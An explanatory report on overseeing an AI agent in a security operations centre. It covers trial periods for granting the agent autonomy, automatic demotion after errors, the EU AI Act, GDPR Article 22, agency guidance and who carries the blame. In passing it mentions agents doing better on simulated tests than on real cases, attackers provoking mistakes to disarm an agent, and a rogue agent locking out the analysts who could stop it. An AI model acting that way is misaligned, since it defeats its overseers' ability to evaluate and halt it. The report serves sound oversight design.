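Suppose a SOC will let the agent disable accounts on its own once it is 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100 of the agent's recommendations are wrong. Reaching that confidence takes about 300 recommendations without a mistake. The trial would last two months if the agent recommends disabling five ordinary accounts a day, but 25 years if it recommends disabling one payment account a month. An agent can't realistically earn authority over rare, critical actions from its record alone. The SOC can add simulated cases, but the agent may do better on those than on real ones, so it is safer to keep such actions Supervised.

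The SOC also has to decide which mistakes would lead it to withdraw an agent's authority. Zeltser's example of a trigger is the removal of two legitimate messages in a quarter. Such a count is easy to apply, but it depends on how many actions the agent takes as well as how often it is wrong. If the trigger were two wrongful lockouts, an agent that disabled 400 accounts a quarter with a 1% error rate would meet it in about 91% of quarters. An agent that disabled 20 accounts with a 5% error rate would meet it in only 26%. A SOC could use an error rate for ordinary mistakes and demote the agent after a single serious one, such as wrongly disabling the payment account.

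The gateway can demote the agent automatically by returning the action to Supervised until a person restores the higher level. In their joint guidance on AI agents, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies similarly recommend automatic limits on an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. But during a real attack at 3 a.m., a demoted agent can do nothing until someone wakes up, and an intruder might provoke a mistake to disarm it. The SOC should therefore demote the agent only for the action that went wrong and call a person immediately.

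Zeltser also counts a new model as a reason to reopen the decision, because the agent was given its autonomy based on the old model's performance. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's experiments support this, since models with the same instructions differed greatly in when they acted alone. The rule is harder to apply to an agent like Blackpoint's, which keeps retraining. A SOC could ask the vendor for fixed versions and roll out each new one in stages.

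### Which rules are binding?

Few binding rules directly address how a SOC should oversee an agent, and most of the specific advice is voluntary. The table covers the main EU laws and the guidance from the US, Australia and their partners.

| Rule or guidance | Status | Relevance to a SOC agent |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14, on human oversight | Binding on high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | Probably doesn't cover most SOC agents |
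| EU AI Act, Article 4, on AI literacy | Binding now | Employers must support their staff in learning about AI |
| EU data-protection law, Article 22 | Binding now | May cover long or serious lockouts |
| Guidance on SIEM and SOAR software, May 2025 | Voluntary | Covers automated playbooks |
| Joint guidance on AI agents, May 2026 | Voluntary | Covers agents of all kinds |
| US practices for rogue AI agents, October 2026 | Voluntary | Covers incidents that an agent causes |

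### Does the EU AI Act cover a SOC agent?

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text of the Act's rule on human oversight. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems;
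- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Another article requires the organization that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

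Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires oversight to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. It does not require a person to approve every action, so a human on the loop, who monitors the agent and can intervene, might be enough. The article requires confirmation by two people only for certain biometric identification systems, and it sets no minimum time for a review. Its requirement that people be able to halt the system in a safe state would be difficult to meet in a SOC, where stopping the agent isn't always safe.

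These duties apply only if a SOC agent counts as high-risk. The most obvious route is the Act's category for critical infrastructure. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing on the Commission's draft guidelines, lists three conditions, all of which the system must meet:

1. The provider intends it as a safety component.
2. It helps to manage or operate critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.
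3. The organization using it has official status as a "critical entity" under a separate EU law.

Most SOC agents probably fail the first condition. Recital 55 of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, says that components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not qualify as safety components. A recital helps courts interpret a law but does not create duties. In line with Recital 55, the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, which gives examples from the draft guidelines, treats AI that monitors a power grid's networks for intruders as not high-risk.

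But the system in that example only alerts security staff and runs separately from the systems that control the grid. An agent that can isolate a control-room computer is less clearly exempt, because its mistake could interrupt the power supply. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, includes a provision that AI systems count as safety components if their failure would endanger health and safety. A vendor could cite the recital and reply that it intends the agent solely for cybersecurity, while critics could cite the new provision. No court has settled the question.

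The hospital's scan server is a clearer case. Hospitals are not on this category's list of critical infrastructure, even though isolating the server could injure a patient. AI in medical devices can be high-risk by another route, but an agent that monitors a hospital's whole network is not normally part of a device.

An agent might also fall under the Act's employment category, which includes AI that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers' behavior. Looking for stolen passwords is a different purpose, but scoring employees for signs that they may leak data comes closer to that category. The Act has exceptions for low-risk systems in its listed categories, but according to Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act, these don't apply to systems that profile people.

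The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules. They apply from December 2, 2027 to the listed uses, including critical infrastructure and employment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. The rules apply to systems already in use by the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A private company could therefore buy a high-risk agent in early 2027 and stay outside the rules until the agent's design changes significantly. It is unclear whether replacing its language model would count as a significant change.

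The delay is partly due to late technical standards. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research timeline updated to October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then.

### Can an agent legally lock out an employee?

The AI Act leaves the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in force. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The clerk's Manchester office is outside the EU, so the example here is the same login at the company's Dublin office.

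If the agent disables the Dublin clerk's account without approval, the decision is fully automated, but losing access for an hour probably isn't a significant enough effect for Article 22 to apply. It might apply if the clerk lost several days' pay, or if the employer treated the agent's finding as proof of misconduct. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam applied Article 22 to Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Those drivers had a much stronger case than the clerk would, because they could not earn money through Uber without their accounts.

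An approval button does not necessarily take a decision outside Article 22. European data-protection authorities expect the review to be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. A 20-second approval based only on evidence the agent selected might not meet that standard. Article 22 allows some automated decisions, such as those necessary for a contract, but the employer must then let the affected person ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

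Avoiding automated lockouts altogether has legal risks too, because the GDPR also requires companies to protect personal data, and an intruder using the clerk's account may copy customers' records. The company can reduce both risks by keeping automatic lockouts short, giving employees a number to call, and never disciplining anyone on the agent's verdict alone. It also has to keep up with changes in the law. The Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025, and EU countries may give workers stronger protection from employers' AI than the AI Act provides.

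### What official guidance recommends

In May 2025, Australian, US and partner agencies published guidance on SIEM and SOAR software. They recommended using automated response to help human incident responders, not to replace them.

On May 1, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced stricter joint guidance on AI agents from six agencies. The agencies tell organizations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to require human approval before any high-impact action. The system's designers or operators should decide when an agent needs approval, rather than the agent itself. An agent that is uncertain should stop and ask a person by default.

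Taken literally, this advice would probably stop an agent from disabling an administrator's account at 3 a.m., even for an hour. The agencies wrote it for all kinds of agents, including ones that handle purchases or customer support, where delay usually does less harm than in a SOC. They also recommend classifying actions by their impact, likelihood and reversibility, so a SOC could argue that a one-hour lockout of five accounts is not high-impact. A SOC that does so should write down its reasons, because an insurer or a court may ask for them after an accident.

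*US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that CISA, the NSA and the standards agency NIST published ten voluntary practices in October. They cover preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents with rogue agents. A SOC needs a similar plan for its own agents, because an agent that can disable accounts may go wrong and lock out the analysts who are supposed to stop it.

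### Does the approver take the blame?

When an agent disables the wrong account, the records may show only that an analyst approved the action. The analyst may then become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over the system. This protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

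There seems to be no public case of a SOC analyst taking the blame for an AI agent's mistake, so the evidence comes from other fields. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) discusses the UK Post Office scandal, in which faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 local branch managers. The software did not use AI, and the managers had not approved its decisions, but the case shows how readily an organization may believe a computer over the people who use it.

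Tesla's Autopilot is a closer comparison because drivers were supposed to supervise it. US regulators found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. They also concluded that Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. A driver who ignores warnings is partly at fault, and so is a company that could foresee this. Kahn and colleagues add that autonomous vehicle crashes are often blamed on the software rather than the human operator.

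The danger for analysts is still plausible. If the payment account from the earlier example had gone offline after a 20-second approval, the company could have blamed a £41,000 loss on the analyst without asking why the screen didn't mention payments. It would then have had little reason to fix the screen, and the next analyst could have made the same mistake. Analysts who expect to be blamed may also start refusing justified requests.

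But there is a good case for naming one accountable person. If nobody is accountable, the vendor can blame the SOC's settings, the engineers can blame the model, and the analysts can blame the time limit. The joint guidance describes how several agents can each make part of a decision, so nobody can tell afterward which part caused the error. A named person has a reason to watch error rates and reject a risky increase in authority before anything goes wrong, and employees know to bring complaints to that person.

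The company can get these benefits without making the approver a scapegoat. Zeltser's matrix lists the accountable person and the gate in separate columns. In the sample row, the head of the SOC chose the five-account limit and the time allowed for approval, and should answer for the consequences of both. The analyst should answer only for how they used the information and time they had. They should have to explain ignoring a clear warning that the account ran payments, but not missing that fact if their screen left it out.

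The head of the SOC could become a scapegoat too, if the company gives them the title but not the means to do the job. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) deals with a similar problem at companies that develop general-purpose AI models. The code divides responsibility for serious risks into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, and calls for the people responsible to have enough staff, money, information and computing power.

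The code doesn't apply to SOCs, but they could adopt the principle. The accountable person should be able to see the agent's error rates, reduce its authority without asking permission, and pay for a second analyst at night. If senior managers refuse to fund this, they should sign a statement accepting the remaining risk themselves. A company that pays an outside firm to watch its systems at night also needs someone on its own staff who can overrule that firm at any hour.
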